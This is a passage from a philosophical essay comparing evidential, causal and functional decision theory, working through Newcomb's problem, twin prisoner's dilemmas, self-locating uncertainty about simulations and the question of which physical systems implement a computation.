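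Let p be a proposition, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be a partition of it, which is a list of mutually exclusive ways for p to be true that leaves none out. The desirability of p is then:

Des(p) = Σᵢ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p)

This is an average of how good the different ways p could be true would be, weighted by how likely each is if p is true. The EDT formula is this average for an act, with the ways of performing the act divided up by the state of the world.

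In evidential decision theory, the result is the same however we divide up the states. For Newcomb's problem, we have so far used the states "the box is full" and "the box is empty", but we could use "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" instead. One-boxing is then worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000, as before.

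Not every formula has this property. If we weighted the outcomes by the plain probability of each state instead of its probability given the act, two-boxing would come out ahead by 1,000 with "full" and "empty" as the states, but one-boxing would come out ahead by 979,000 with "right" and "wrong". Lewis noticed this problem and allowed only states that specify how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes later causal formulas, by Howard Sobel and James Joyce, that work with any partition. So EDT isn't alone in having the property, but it doesn't rely on causation to get it. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) counts this as a merit, since EDT's advice is much less sensitive to how someone sets out the problem.

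However, EDT is sensitive to which proposition stands for the act. If a proposition's value is an average over the ways it could be true, a narrower proposition can have a different value. For the person who would like to skip church, "I stay at home" is worth 2, because he would probably do it by forgetting or oversleeping, while "I decide to stay at home" is worth −95. Going to church is worth 0, so EDT recommends staying at home if the act is the behaviour and going to church if it is the decision. Hedden prefers the decision because advice should still look good to someone who acts on it, and that reason applies to EDT as much as to CDT.

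EDT does better than CDT in the scanner example. The agent's hand always follows the motor command, so the command and the movement towards one box are equally strong evidence that the scanner read "one box". One-boxing is therefore worth 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000, whichever event we call the act. Choosing a different event as the act can change EDT's verdict only if, as far as the agent knows, one event might occur without the other.

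### A 99% match under two codes

Now suppose that the twin's voltage matches the agent's with probability 0.99, whichever button she presses. If she presses the round one, he almost certainly does too, and cooperating is worth 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 0 = 2.97. If she presses the square one, defecting is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04.

Under the reversed code, the twin's high voltage means "defect", but it still makes him press the round button. If she presses the round button, she is therefore 99% sure that he outputs "defect". She gets 3 if he does, and cooperating is worth 2.97. If she presses the square button, she is 99% sure that he outputs "cooperate". She gets 1 if he does, and defecting is worth 1.04.

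Relabelling lowers the probability that the two labels match from 99% to 1%, but it also changes the payoffs attached to the labels. Keeping the probability at 99% would change the agent's beliefs about which button the twin presses, which the relabelling test doesn't allow. EDT passes the test under every code and doesn't need a rule for when two brains compute the same function.

### A fair bit that always agrees

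EDT can also easily exclude trivial implementations. Suppose a physical bit is equally likely to be 1 or 0, independently of the agent's choice, and after the bit and the choice are both settled, we pick a mapping that makes the bit match her choice.

| Her button | Bit | Mapping chosen afterwards | The bit's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| round | 1 | 1 means "cooperate" | "cooperate" |
| round | 0 | 0 means "cooperate" | "cooperate" |
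| square | 1 | 1 means "defect" | "defect" |
| square | 0 | 0 means "defect" | "defect" |

The label matches her choice in every row. If she presses the round button, the probability that the bit's label is "cooperate" is 1, but the probability that the bit is 1 is still one half. We produced the match by waiting to see which button she pressed, so the label adds no information to what we already knew about the button.

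Suppose the economy grows if the bit is 1 and stagnates if it is 0, and that growth is worth 10 to her and stagnation 0. The chance of growth adds 5 to the value of each option. Cooperating is then worth 7.97 and defecting 6.04, so she still cooperates. Putnam's rock doesn't affect her choice for the same reason, since finding a mapping after the fact doesn't make any physical outcome more likely given her act.

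EDT doesn't always exclude the economy, though. If the agent had good evidence that growth would accompany defection 99% of the time, and stagnation would accompany cooperation equally often, defecting would be worth 1.04 + 9.9 = 10.94 and cooperating 2.97 + 0.1 = 3.07. She would defect for the sake of growth she can't cause, much as she would under FDT's generous rule. If the correlation is real and the agent knows about it, a supporter of EDT can't dismiss the economy as irrelevant, as MacAskill does. But the supporter can add that a past coincidence is poor evidence for such a correlation.

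### A predictor who goes by nationality

MacAskill also imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. She isn't running anyone's algorithm, so he expects FDT to recommend two-boxing. For EDT, the example raises the question of how to describe the act. Suppose 2,000 people have faced the boxes, and the predictor filled the opaque box for every Scot and left it empty for every English person.

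| | Number who one-boxed | Number who two-boxed | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scots | 900 | 100 | full |
| English | 100 | 900 | empty |

Of the 1,000 one-boxers, 900 found a full box, as did 100 of the 1,000 two-boxers. On these figures, "someone one-boxes" is worth 900,000 and "someone two-boxes" is worth 101,000. But for a Scot, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000 and two-boxing 1,001,000, and for an English person, one-boxing is worth 0 and two-boxing 1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth more within each nation, even though it is worth less when the two are combined. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* wrote that an English person has probability 0 of getting the million by one-boxing, so EDT, too, might recommend two-boxing.

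The agent isn't free to choose among these descriptions. In the version of EDT that Yudkowsky and Soares set out, she conditions on both the act and what she has observed. If she knows she is Scottish, her credences already take that into account, so she should two-box. If she grew up abroad and doesn't know where her parents came from, one-boxing is evidence that she is Scottish, so she should one-box.

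"A Scot one-boxes" is also the wrong proposition for another reason. She already believes that some Scot or other will one-box, so it would tell her almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an act in deliberation is a first-person proposition, which refers to the agent directly and not by any description of her. (If she might be one of several copies, she also needs credences about which one she is.)

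Knowing her nationality may not remove every correlation, though. Suppose the predictor relies on a survey of how Scots choose. Demski, discussing how FDT might treat this kind of predictor, imagines that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children and that it helps to explain why they two-box. If the agent is one of them, her choice is some evidence about how the others chose, and so about the survey. Weak evidence can be enough in Newcomb's problem, because EDT recommends one-boxing whenever it makes a full box more probable than two-boxing does by over a tenth of a percentage point (1,000/1,000,000). So EDT's advice may depend on how much she thinks other readers of the fairy tale resemble her.

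### Similar agents

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that EDT requires only associations, which we can estimate by recording what similar agents observed, what they did and how well they fared in the same decision problem. But we would have to decide in what respects the agents must be similar.

Suppose the agent and her twin are both decision theorists. In past experiments, identical twins made the same choice 90% of the time, and pairs of decision theorists did so 60% of the time. If she relies on the figure for twins, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4, but if she relies on the figure for decision theorists, the values are 1.8 and 2.6. She would like to know about identical twins who are both decision theorists, but no such pair has taken part in the experiments. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem.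 Narrower classes, down to the one that contains only her, fit her better but contain fewer cases.

Using everything she knows settled the question of nationality, but it doesn't settle this one. As a Bayesian would say, she needn't pick a class, because her credence should reflect both sets of data and her prior beliefs. But two agents with the same data and different priors could end up with credences of 0.65 and 0.8 that the twin will match. Only the second is above 5/7, so under EDT the first agent should defect and the second should cooperate.

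Her own reasoning may also be relevant. Suppose she is considering voting because it would be good news about turnout. If her choice were typical of the 100,000 people in her district, it might be evidence about thousands of votes. But she knows that this is her reason, and few people vote for it. The relevant proposition is closer to "I vote after reasoning like this", which may be evidence about only a few dozen people. The more unusual her reasoning is, the weaker her act is as evidence about anyone else.

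### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells argued that once an agent takes her own motives into account, EDT gives the same advice as CDT. In the smoking lesion, suppose that 90% of smokers and 10% of abstainers have the lesion. The probability of cancer is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892 given smoking and 0.108 given abstaining. If the agent conditions only on the act, smoking is worth 1,000 + 108,000 = 109,000 and abstaining is worth 892,000, so she abstains.

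But she can notice whether she has the love of smoking that the lesion causes. Suppose that she does, and that 90% of people who love smoking have the lesion, whether or not they smoke. Her risk is now 0.892 either way. Smoking is worth 109,000 and abstaining 108,000, so she smokes. Her love of smoking is already evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence of it. In the usual terminology, the desire screens off the act from the lesion. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence because it relies on something the agent can feel in herself.

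Eells uses the same reasoning to argue for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If the agent knows the motives behind her choice, the box is equally likely to be full whichever option she takes, so EDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does.

The defence fails in the twin prisoner's dilemma if the twin always does what the agent does. Whatever she knows about her motives, the probability that he cooperates given that she cooperates is 1, as long as she might still cooperate. Introspection could remove the correlation only by making her certain what she will do. The defence can work if the two match 99% of the time and only because they have the same motives. Once she knows her motives, she would treat his probability of cooperating as the same whatever she does, and defect.

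The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another objection, from Lewis and John Pollock, that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires or don't choose in accordance with them, and that a decision theory should advise these agents too. Paul Horwich added that someone might know her beliefs and desires but not how they produce her choice. If she doubts that she maximises expected utility, her choice can still give her evidence about the prediction.

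Eells responded with a version in which the agent keeps revising her credences as she deliberates. Sobel argued that even this version doesn't make the two theories agree in every problem. Simon Huttegger, who developed the approach further in 2023, accepts that the theories may disagree if the predictor knows more than the agent does about how she decides. That condition is natural in Newcomb's problem, since we normally imagine a predictor who understands people better than they understand themselves.

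These exchanges make EDT's advice hard to work out, but they reveal less indeterminacy than they might seem to. How well an agent knows her own motives is a fact about her, so EDT can recommend one-boxing to an agent who knows little about them and two-boxing to one who knows more. Which recommendation applies is less clear within a single deliberation. If an agent learns about her motives as she reasons, EDT might favour one-boxing after a minute and two-boxing after an hour, and Jeffrey's formula contains no rule for when to stop.

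### Proving what one will do

Demski's example of an agent that knows too much about itself is a computer program that can prove what it will do. Suppose such a program has a complete description of itself and of Newcomb's problem, and proves that it will take both boxes. Its credence in "I take one box" is now 0, so to find the probability that the box is full given that it takes one box, it would have to divide 0 by 0.

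Jeffrey's theory ranks only propositions with a probability above zero. Since the program has proved that it will take both boxes, it gives one-boxing probability zero, and EDT selects two-boxing as the only option left. If the program had proved that it would take one box, EDT would have selected one-boxing for the same reason. In either case, EDT can't compare the two options, so it can't help the program choose between them.

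*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) raises this problem and considers making the agent slightly uncertain about its own behaviour, but finds the remedy unsatisfactory. One difficulty is that the answer depends on the source of the uncertainty. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a faulty motor makes the program's arm take one box after the program has chosen two. The predictor studied the program and not the motor, so the opaque box is probably empty even if the arm takes only that box. One-boxing is worth 10,000 and two-boxing 11,000. Now suppose instead that the program itself has a one-in-a-billion chance of choosing one box, by a process that the predictor's model reproduces. One-boxing is then worth 990,000. Making the chance smaller wouldn't change the verdict in either case.

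A real machine's motor has some failure rate, which is an ordinary physical fact. If the program uses its actual credences, it gets a definite answer, though perhaps a bad one, because the answer depends on what tends to accompany malfunctions. Very unlikely human acts raise a similar problem. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, someone who would normally take a larger bill considers taking a $1 bill instead. Given that she takes the $1, she probably has a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But she shouldn't conclude from this that taking the $1 is a good idea.

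Other responses change the agent's credences about its own acts. Isaac Levi held that people can't assign probabilities to their acts while deliberating about them. If he is right, Jeffrey's formula breaks down for every option, not just the ones the agent has ruled out. Joyce replied that a deliberating agent can assign such probabilities, and that if she regards herself as free, they needn't match her prior evidence about what she would do. This could help a person whose friends have always found her predictable. It is harder to apply to a program with a proof of what it will do, because standard probability theory assigns every mathematical truth a probability of 1.

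Demski mentions logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. A program that used it could still be unsure of its own output while deciding. He thinks supporters of EDT must either handle cases in which an agent has proved which act it will take or show convincingly that such cases can't arise.

Consider a program that searches for proofs about what it will do, and then does the opposite of whatever it proves. If its proofs are always correct, it will never find one, because it would then act against the proof and make its conclusion false. But the program could still become almost certain of its choice in some way other than by proof.

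The problem of self-prediction is therefore real, but it is quite different from MacAskill's objection to FDT. It is clear which event is the program's act, and a new mapping would neither create nor remove the difficulty. CDT can also avoid the problem, because it can assign a probability to the box being full if the program took one box without dividing by the probability of that act.

### Credences about other minds

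A supporter of EDT could say that the remaining indeterminacy is in the agent's credences, and that every Bayesian already faces it there. CDT needs credences too. Whether someone should carry an umbrella depends on how likely she thinks rain is, and nobody rejects CDT because it recommends different acts to people with different credences.

Some indeterminacy in credences also makes no difference to what anyone should do. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if she were maximising desirability in Jeffrey's sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, her preferences needn't determine a unique probability function. For example, she might think rain and dry weather equally likely and value them at −1 and 1, or she might be 75% sure of dry weather and value rain at −2 and dry weather at 2/3. In both cases the average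 is 0, so she prefers dry weather to leaving the matter open, and prefers leaving it open to rain. If nothing but her preferences determined her credences, there would be no fact about which of these credences she has, but her ranking of the options would be the same.

Critics of EDT can reply that credences about other minds depend on unstated judgements of similarity, and that these do affect her choice. She has probably never seen her twin in this situation. She expects him to choose as she does because she thinks he is like her in the ways that matter. If he is a physical duplicate, she can cite the similarity of their brains. If he is a robot built from quite different parts, her reason is presumably that he runs the same program, and EDT then seems to need the same facts about implementation that cause problems for FDT.

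EDT needs them in a weaker sense. For an agent who follows EDT, "he runs the same program" is a hypothesis about which button the robot will press. She can state the hypothesis in any code, provided she translates the robot's output back into buttons, and she can abandon it if the robot keeps pressing the wrong button. Whether a version of FDT restricted to such hypotheses would still differ from EDT is a separate question.

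The critics are right that the judgement has a large effect. Unlike CDT's recommendation, EDT's changes when her credence in a match passes 5/7. Her credence might not be precise. If we can say only that it lies between 0.6 and 0.8, cooperating has a lower expected value than defecting at 0.6 (1.8 against 2.6) and a higher one at 0.8 (2.4 against 1.8), and there may be no fact about which act EDT recommends. If so, Premise 4 of the counter-charge is true of EDT in this case, because her beliefs about the twin's behaviour are vague.

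A supporter of FDT might extend the comparison with a puzzle from Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose that the twin has matched the agent in 100 earlier rounds. This record fits both the pattern "he always matches" and the pattern "he matches for 100 rounds and then does the opposite". If the agent projects the second pattern with 99% confidence, cooperating is worth 0.03 and defecting 4.96. The record alone doesn't determine which pattern to project, just as the twin's voltages don't determine which code to use. So if critics may use any mapping against FDT, perhaps FDT's supporters may use any pattern against EDT.

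The comparison is fair up to a point, but CDT and FDT also need predictions, and so do people in everyday life, for example when they trust a floor to hold their weight. Patterns also differ from codes because the agent can test them. The two patterns predict different button presses from the twin in round 101, so she can find out then which pattern was wrong. She could never learn from further rounds which of the two codes for his voltages is correct, because they agree about every button he will ever press.

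## Counting the agent's possible copies

So far, the agent has always known which physical process she is. She may not know if a predictor might be simulating her, or if a duplicate of her is in another room, and she has to divide her credence among the processes she might be. This self-locating uncertainty is the strongest support for the counter-charge, because she needs a list of candidates before she can assign credences, and a process seems to belong on the list only if it implements her. An agent who follows CDT or EDT would then need the same facts about implementation as one who follows FDT.

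### Buttons in two rooms

The blog post *Naturalized induction* makes this case with two examples. In "One Button Per Agent", two similar agents with the same goals sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Pressing the button in room 1 is worth 1, and pressing the one in room 2 is worth −50. The agent knows that the person in room 1 is an instance of her, and she must decide whether to press the button in front of her.

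If the person in room 2 is also an instance of her, she could be in either room. If she gives each room equal credence, pressing is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 50 = −24.5, so under CDT she should not press. If the person in room 2 is not an instance of her, she must be in room 1, and under CDT she should press for a gain of 1. Under EDT, she should not press in either case, provided the two agents' choices are strongly correlated. If they always match, pressing is worth 1 − 50 = −49.

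EDT's verdict changes in "One Button Per World". There are two possible worlds, equally likely at the outset, with one agent and one button in each. Pressing the button is worth 1 in world 1 and −50 in world 2, and the agent knows that the person in world 1 is an instance of her. If the person in world 2 is also an instance of her, finding herself in front of a button gives her no evidence about which world is real, and pressing is worth −24.5. If not, she wouldn't exist in world 2, so world 1 must be the real one and pressing is worth 1. CDT gives the same verdicts as EDT.

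Relabelling the twin's voltages made no difference to EDT because the agent's credences about buttons stayed the same. But in "One Button Per World", a judgement about implementation determines what her credences about the world should be.

*Naturalized induction* also argues that CDT depends on such judgements more than EDT does. CDT does not treat correlation with a process as control over it, so an agent who follows CDT can influence what a process does only if she might be that process. The post gives a reason to doubt that there are objective facts about implementation, which is that no test seems able to establish them. We also can't count every process whose outputs match the agent's, because two processes could have the same outputs but different experiences, much as merge sort and insertion sort always put a list in the same order but by different steps.

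According to the post, theories in FDT's family escape the problem. It proposes that the agent pretend to be a fictional being outside the physical world and consider only how events in the world correlate with that being's choice, so she doesn't need a list of candidates. But she would refuse to press the button in "One Button Per World" even if world 2 plainly contained nobody like her. The proposal also does little to help FDT as its founders present it, because it relies on correlations, as EDT does.

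### A causal theorist who may be the simulation

Scott Aaronson and Radford Neal suggested in the 2000s that an agent in Newcomb's problem should consider whether she is the predictor's simulation. Suppose that the predictor runs a detailed simulation of her and fills the opaque box if and only if the simulation one-boxes. The simulation can't tell that it is one, because if it could, it might choose differently from the real person and make the prediction wrong. Suppose also that the agent cares only about how much money the real person receives.

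Let c be her credence that she is the simulation. If she is, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's box. If she isn't, one-boxing costs the real person $1,000. The expected advantage of one-boxing is therefore:

1,000,000c − 1,000(1 − c) = 1,001,000c − 1,000

CDT recommends one-boxing whenever c is above 1/1001. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer calculate in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) that one-boxing is ahead by $499,500 at c = ½. The reasoning is entirely causal, since the simulation chooses before the predictor fills the box. But if simulations don't count as possible copies of the agent, c is 0 and CDT recommends two-boxing. CDT's recommendation in the problem philosophers most often use to explain it therefore depends on a judgement about implementation.

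The exact value of c matters much less. In a variant that Cooper and colleagues discuss, the predictor tosses a coin. On heads she fills the box at random, and on tails she simulates the agent and follows the simulation's choice, so she is right 75% of the time. Philosophers called "halfers" hold that the agent learns nothing about the coin from finding herself in the problem, so her credence in tails is still ½ and her credence in being the simulation is ¼. "Thirders" divide her credence equally among being the real person after heads, the real person after tails, and the simulation, so her credence in being the simulation is ⅓. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff, by $249,250 on the first view and about $332,667 on the second, so CDT recommends it on both.

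Cooper and colleagues also ask whether the agent should think she might be the prediction even if the predictor doesn't run a simulation. If behaviour or function alone determines what counts as a copy of her, something that always matches her choice might count as one. This would make the list of things she might be much harder to defend, because few people would take seriously the idea that they are a prediction.

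### Rocks on the list

If the simulation is a candidate because some mapping matches its states to the agent's algorithm, then a rock might be a candidate too, under a contrived mapping. Suppose we add n such instances and call them idle, because nothing the agent cares about depends on what they "choose". If she has equal credence in each of the n + 2 candidates, the advantage of one-boxing is:

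(1,000,000 − 1,000) / (n + 2) = 999,000 / (n + 2)

This is positive for every n. The idle instances reduce her credence that she is the simulation and her credence that she is the real person by the same proportion, so the ranking of the options stays the same.

| Candidates | Credence in each | Advantage of one-boxing | CDT's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real person and simulation | 1/2 | 499,500 | one-box |
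| Real person, simulation and 998 rocks | 1/1000 | 999 | one-box |
| Real person only | 1 | −1,000 | two-box |
| Real person and 999 rocks | 1/1000 | −1 | two-box |

So CDT's verdict depends on whether the simulation counts as a copy of the agent, but not on how many rocks count as copies. Cooper and colleagues prove a similar result for a wide class of problems. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to decide twice and whose choices resemble Dorothea's only imperfectly. Dorothea can treat Theodora as running three simulations of Dorothea for each decision, usually following the majority and occasionally doing the opposite. If Dorothea gives every instance equal weight, her credence that she is the real Dorothea rather than a simulation is 1/7. She could instead suppose that Theodora runs four simulations each time and ignores one,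 which would lower that credence to 1/9. Cooper and colleagues show that such a change does not affect which policies CDT accepts.

The result for rocks depends on equal weights. One-boxing is better only if the agent's credence in being the simulation is more than a thousandth of her credence in being the real person. If those credences are 0.0005 and 0.9, with the rest spread over rocks, one-boxing is worth 500 − 900 = −400 relative to two-boxing. Equal weights are impossible if contrived mappings yield infinitely many candidates, because any positive credence, repeated infinitely often, adds up to more than 1. The agent would then have to leave out the idle candidates or weight them unequally.

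The candidates must also be idle, meaning that their outputs don't affect anything the agent cares about. Take MacAskill's economic process, and suppose that "one-box" corresponds to a slump that the agent regards as equivalent to losing $2,000,000. If she has credence ⅓ in being each of the real person, the simulation and the economy, the expected advantage of one-boxing is (1,000,000 − 1,000 − 2,000,000)/3, or about −333,667, so CDT recommends two-boxing. CDT could previously ignore the economy because pressing a button doesn't cause growth, but it can't if the agent might be the economy.

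FDT gives the same advice as CDT in all these equal-weight cases if both count the same instances. An FDT agent assumes every instance makes the same choice and adds up the effects, while a CDT agent with equal credences averages the same effects. For the real person and the simulation, FDT favors one-boxing by 999,000 and CDT by half as much.

Relabelling can change CDT's verdict here as well. Suppose the simulation's output is a voltage, and the predictor fills the box if it is high. If a high voltage means "one-box", the simulation computes the agent's function, and with c = ½ she should one-box. If we decide that a high voltage means "two-box", the simulation computes a different function. Under the strict rule for sameness, it is then no longer an instance of her, so c falls to 0 and she should two-box, although nothing physical has changed. Allowing any recoding restores one-boxing,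 but it also makes the economy count as an instance of her. FDT faces the same dilemma over the twin's voltages.

### Minds and computations

CDT has this trouble only if computing the agent's function is what makes a process a candidate, and Demski thinks it is. He says he needs facts about computation anyway, for anthropic uncertainty. In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he also argued that anyone who denies such facts can't hold a computationalist view of the mind, on which having a mind means running the right computations. Demski himself thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations it runs, and that the physical facts matter only because they determine those computations. On his view, the same computation would therefore involve the same suffering in any material.

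A critic can answer by rejecting the computational view. Suppose she thinks that experience depends on the chemistry of living brains. She can then decide whether she might be a certain process by asking whether it has experiences like hers, without knowing which computation it implements. Renaming a voltage doesn't change brain chemistry, so her list of candidates passes the relabelling test. The list excludes rocks, economies and digital simulations. She still needs a theory of which physical systems have experiences, and nobody has a complete one. Demski's point is therefore effective against critics who accept a computational theory of mind, but much less so against those who don't.

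A commenter on *Naturalized induction* went further, arguing that if no objective facts determine which algorithms are running, then it isn't an objective fact that any agent exists, and no decision theory can be objectively correct. The post's author replied that decision theories might be like priors and ultimate goals, which people also can't justify from anything more basic. The commenter's argument assumes that agents are algorithms, so a critic who thinks agents are living bodies can reject it.

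In a 2026 online debate, a critic of FDT argued more directly against self-locating uncertainty. He said that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and that he knows he is conscious, so he knows he isn't the simulation. One reply was that if he can notice such a difference and it influences his decision, the simulation won't predict him well. Another was that he was in effect denying that such predictors are possible.

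Neither reply refutes the objection. An unconscious simulation could still reproduce the agent's reasoning, "I am conscious, so I am not the simulation, so I will take both boxes", and correctly predict that he will take both. CDT would then recommend two-boxing to him, as in the ordinary version of the problem.

However, the objection requires great confidence that the simulation is not conscious. Suppose the agent has only a 1% credence that it is conscious, and would in that case think herself equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. Then c is 0.005, and the expected payoff of one-boxing is higher by 5,005 − 1,000 = $4,005. Two-boxing is better only if she is more than about 99.8% sure that the simulation has no experiences. That can be stipulated in a thought experiment, but someone facing a real predictor would need a theory of consciousness to be that sure.

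### Agents who care only about themselves

The calculation for Newcomb's problem also assumed that the simulation cares about the real person, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that it might not. Suppose the agent is indexically selfish, meaning she cares only about what happens to *her*, whichever process she is. The simulation ends as soon as it has chosen, so if she is the simulation, neither option gains her anything. If she is the real person, one-boxing costs her $1,000. The advantage of one-boxing is −1,000(1 − c), which is negative unless she is certain that she is the simulation. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing whether or not simulations count, so she doesn't need to settle the question about implementation.

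Wei Dai raised a similar point about MacAskill's case "Bomb" in the 2019 discussion of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and Right is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the prediction was that she would take Right. A note says that this was the prediction. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left.

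Dai asked what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb, an agent who sees one knows that she is real and should take Right. If it sees a bomb, she can't tell whether she is real or simulated. An indexically selfish agent would reason that her choice doesn't matter to her if she is the simulation, and that Left will kill her if she is real, so she should take Right. Dai noted that updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT that he developed, can't represent such an agent. It assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me", so it in effect makes her altruistic towards her copies.

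One commenter replied that, before she opened her eyes, even a selfish person would want to commit herself to taking Left. Dai agreed, but said she could answer that she had made no such commitment. He didn't know how to respond to her unless someone could show that selfish values of this kind are mistaken. The commenter then suggested that she could adopt a utility function that counts only the copies who saw the bomb. Dai answered that she would then no longer be indexically selfish, and might reasonably hesitate to change her values like this.

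If the agent cares about the real person instead, CDT has a different difficulty. Suppose the simulation always sees a bomb and she expects to take Left. The real person then sees a bomb only when the predictor errs, so she is almost certainly the simulation, and taking Left keeps the bomb out of the real person's box. But if she expects to take Right, the simulation and the real person both see a bomb, and she is equally likely to be either. Taking Left would then save $100 but have an even chance of burning the real person to death, so she should take Right. Either way, CDT tells her to do what she already expected to do, and it doesn't tell her which expectation to start from. Cooper and colleagues note that CDT can accept more than one policy in this way. The problem arises even when everyone agrees that the simulation is an instance of her.

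### Deterministic twins

Carlsmith argues that uncertainty about who one is can't rescue CDT, and his main example is a version of the twin prisoner's dilemma. Two exact copies of a deterministic AI system receive identical inputs in separate places. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000, and each wants money only for itself. They must make the same choice, so each will end up with either $1,000,000 or $1,000. Even if neither knows which copy it is, CDT still recommends taking the $1,000, because whichever copy it is, taking the money makes it $1,000 richer and has no effect on what the other sends. Carlsmith thinks this advice is plainly wrong.

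A change in what the agent cares about can reverse CDT's advice. Take the payoffs from the original dilemma (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). Suppose one twin is called Anna, both care only about Anna's payoff, and each thinks she is equally likely to be either twin. Let q be the probability that the other player cooperates. If the agent is Anna, defecting gets Anna 1 + q more than cooperating. If she is the other twin, cooperating gets Anna 4 − q more than defecting. On average, cooperating is better by ½(4 − q) − ½(1 + q) = ½(3 − 2q), which is positive for every q, so CDT recommends it. If only Anna's own brain counts as a candidate, the agent is certain that she is Anna and should defect. With these preferences, CDT's recommendation depends on whether the other brain counts.

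Carlsmith adds that an agent may know which copy she is. One copy might wear a blue hat and the other a red one, or the authorities might have changed one copy's values so that it wants to make paperclips. He thinks each should still cooperate if their choices remain closely correlated and cooperation is valuable enough. CDT recommends defection, and an agent who can see the colour of her hat can work that out without listing the copies she might be.

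Carlsmith offers these cases as evidence against CDT, but they also limit the counter-charge that CDT shares FDT's problem. A causal theorist needs facts about implementation only if the agent is unsure which process she is and cares about what happens to someone she might not be. FDT also requires these facts in the hat case, because its verdict depends on whether two copies with different hats, or different values, still compute the same decision function.

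Carlsmith described his example as a strange power to move a distant copy's arm by moving one's own. In a set of notes responding to him, Soares says he thinks it seems strange only because Carlsmith assumes that "you" refers to one of the two bodies. In his view, if two exact copies are in identical rooms and have made the same observations, both are you, and there is no further fact about which one you really are. He compares this to a quantum coin toss on the view that the world splits into a heads branch and a tails branch. Before you look at the coin, it makes no sense to ask whether you are the person who will see heads or the one who will see tails, because the two haven't yet separated.

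If Soares is right, the agent in Carlsmith's example isn't uncertain about which copy she is, and her act takes place in both rooms. A causal theorist who accepted this would compare the effects of both copies sending the money with those of both keeping it, and CDT would recommend sending it. This is the relocation test with a new candidate for the act, much like including the fourth processor in the robot's act.

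In the case where the copies wear different hats, Soares distinguishes the whole person from her decision algorithm, which is much smaller and which many different people can share. A predictor may be able to tell that someone will one-box without knowing what she would draw on a whiteboard. Soares says that if two people face the same simple game and do the same calculation, the calculation controls what both do, and neither person controls the other. Carlsmith finds this way of speaking coherent but suspects that the disagreement is about words. Soares allows that it might be about how we define "you".

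If it does, the physical facts don't settle whether the agent's act takes place in one room or in both, which supports the counter-charge. But a causal theorist takes on FDT's problem by choice if she adopts Soares's definition, because she then has to say which processes contain the agent's algorithm. The theorist can instead count only what the agent's body does as the agent's act. Then, as long as the agent can see the colour of her hat, the theorist doesn't need to know what the other copy computes.

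## Restricting which implementations count

FDT can't ignore what other copies of the agent compute, but its supporters could restrict which physical processes count as instances of her. CDT leaves out processes that the act doesn't affect, and EDT leaves out processes that the act provides no evidence about, so FDT might adopt a similar causal or evidential limit. A good limit would exclude rocks and MacAskill's economic process but count the twin as an instance however we interpret his voltages. It would also preserve FDT's usual advice about predictors and lesions. FDT's supporters would need a reason to adopt the limit besides these results.

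### States the system could have been in

The best-known causal limit comes from Chalmers. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, he points out that Putnam's mapping describes only what happened to the rock during a few minutes, while an automaton's rules also cover what would happen in other conditions. Chalmers therefore requires that if the automaton goes from A to B, any physical state that maps to A must reliably lead to one that maps to B, however the system got into the first state. The same must hold for rules that the automaton doesn't use during the actual run. The rock fails both requirements. A gust of wind at 12:03 might have put it into a condition that the mapping doesn't cover, and nothing in the rock corresponds to an unused rule, such as one that takes C to D.

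Putnam objected that counterfactual requirements depend on a vague notion of similarity between possible worlds. Chalmers replies that his requirement covers all, or perhaps most, situations in which the system is in the first state, whether or not they resemble the actual one. FDT could therefore adopt this requirement without Lewis's ranking of worlds.

The requirement suits decision theory well, because an FDT agent compares what would follow from each output her function could give. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's conclusion, on which every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton over a finite period. The trace is the sequence of states the automaton passes through on a particular run. Even if Bishop is right, a trace is of little use to an FDT agent, because it contains only the output her function does give.

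For simple automata, the requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Chalmers shows that a system can implement every automaton that has no inputs if it contains a clock, which reliably runs through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. We map the clock's states to the automaton's actual run, and use other settings of the dial for states that the automaton never reaches. If the automaton has inputs, the system also needs a memory that records them, and it must produce the right outputs. A machine with these parts that always outputs 0 could therefore implement an automaton that works out whether each number is prime and outputs 0 whatever the answer.

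Chalmers finds this counterintuitive, so he turns to automata whose states have many parts, and requires each part to correspond to a separate region of the physical system. A contrived system could still meet this requirement, but every part of it would have to record the previous state of all the others. With three parts, the system would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers concludes that no realistic system could do this.

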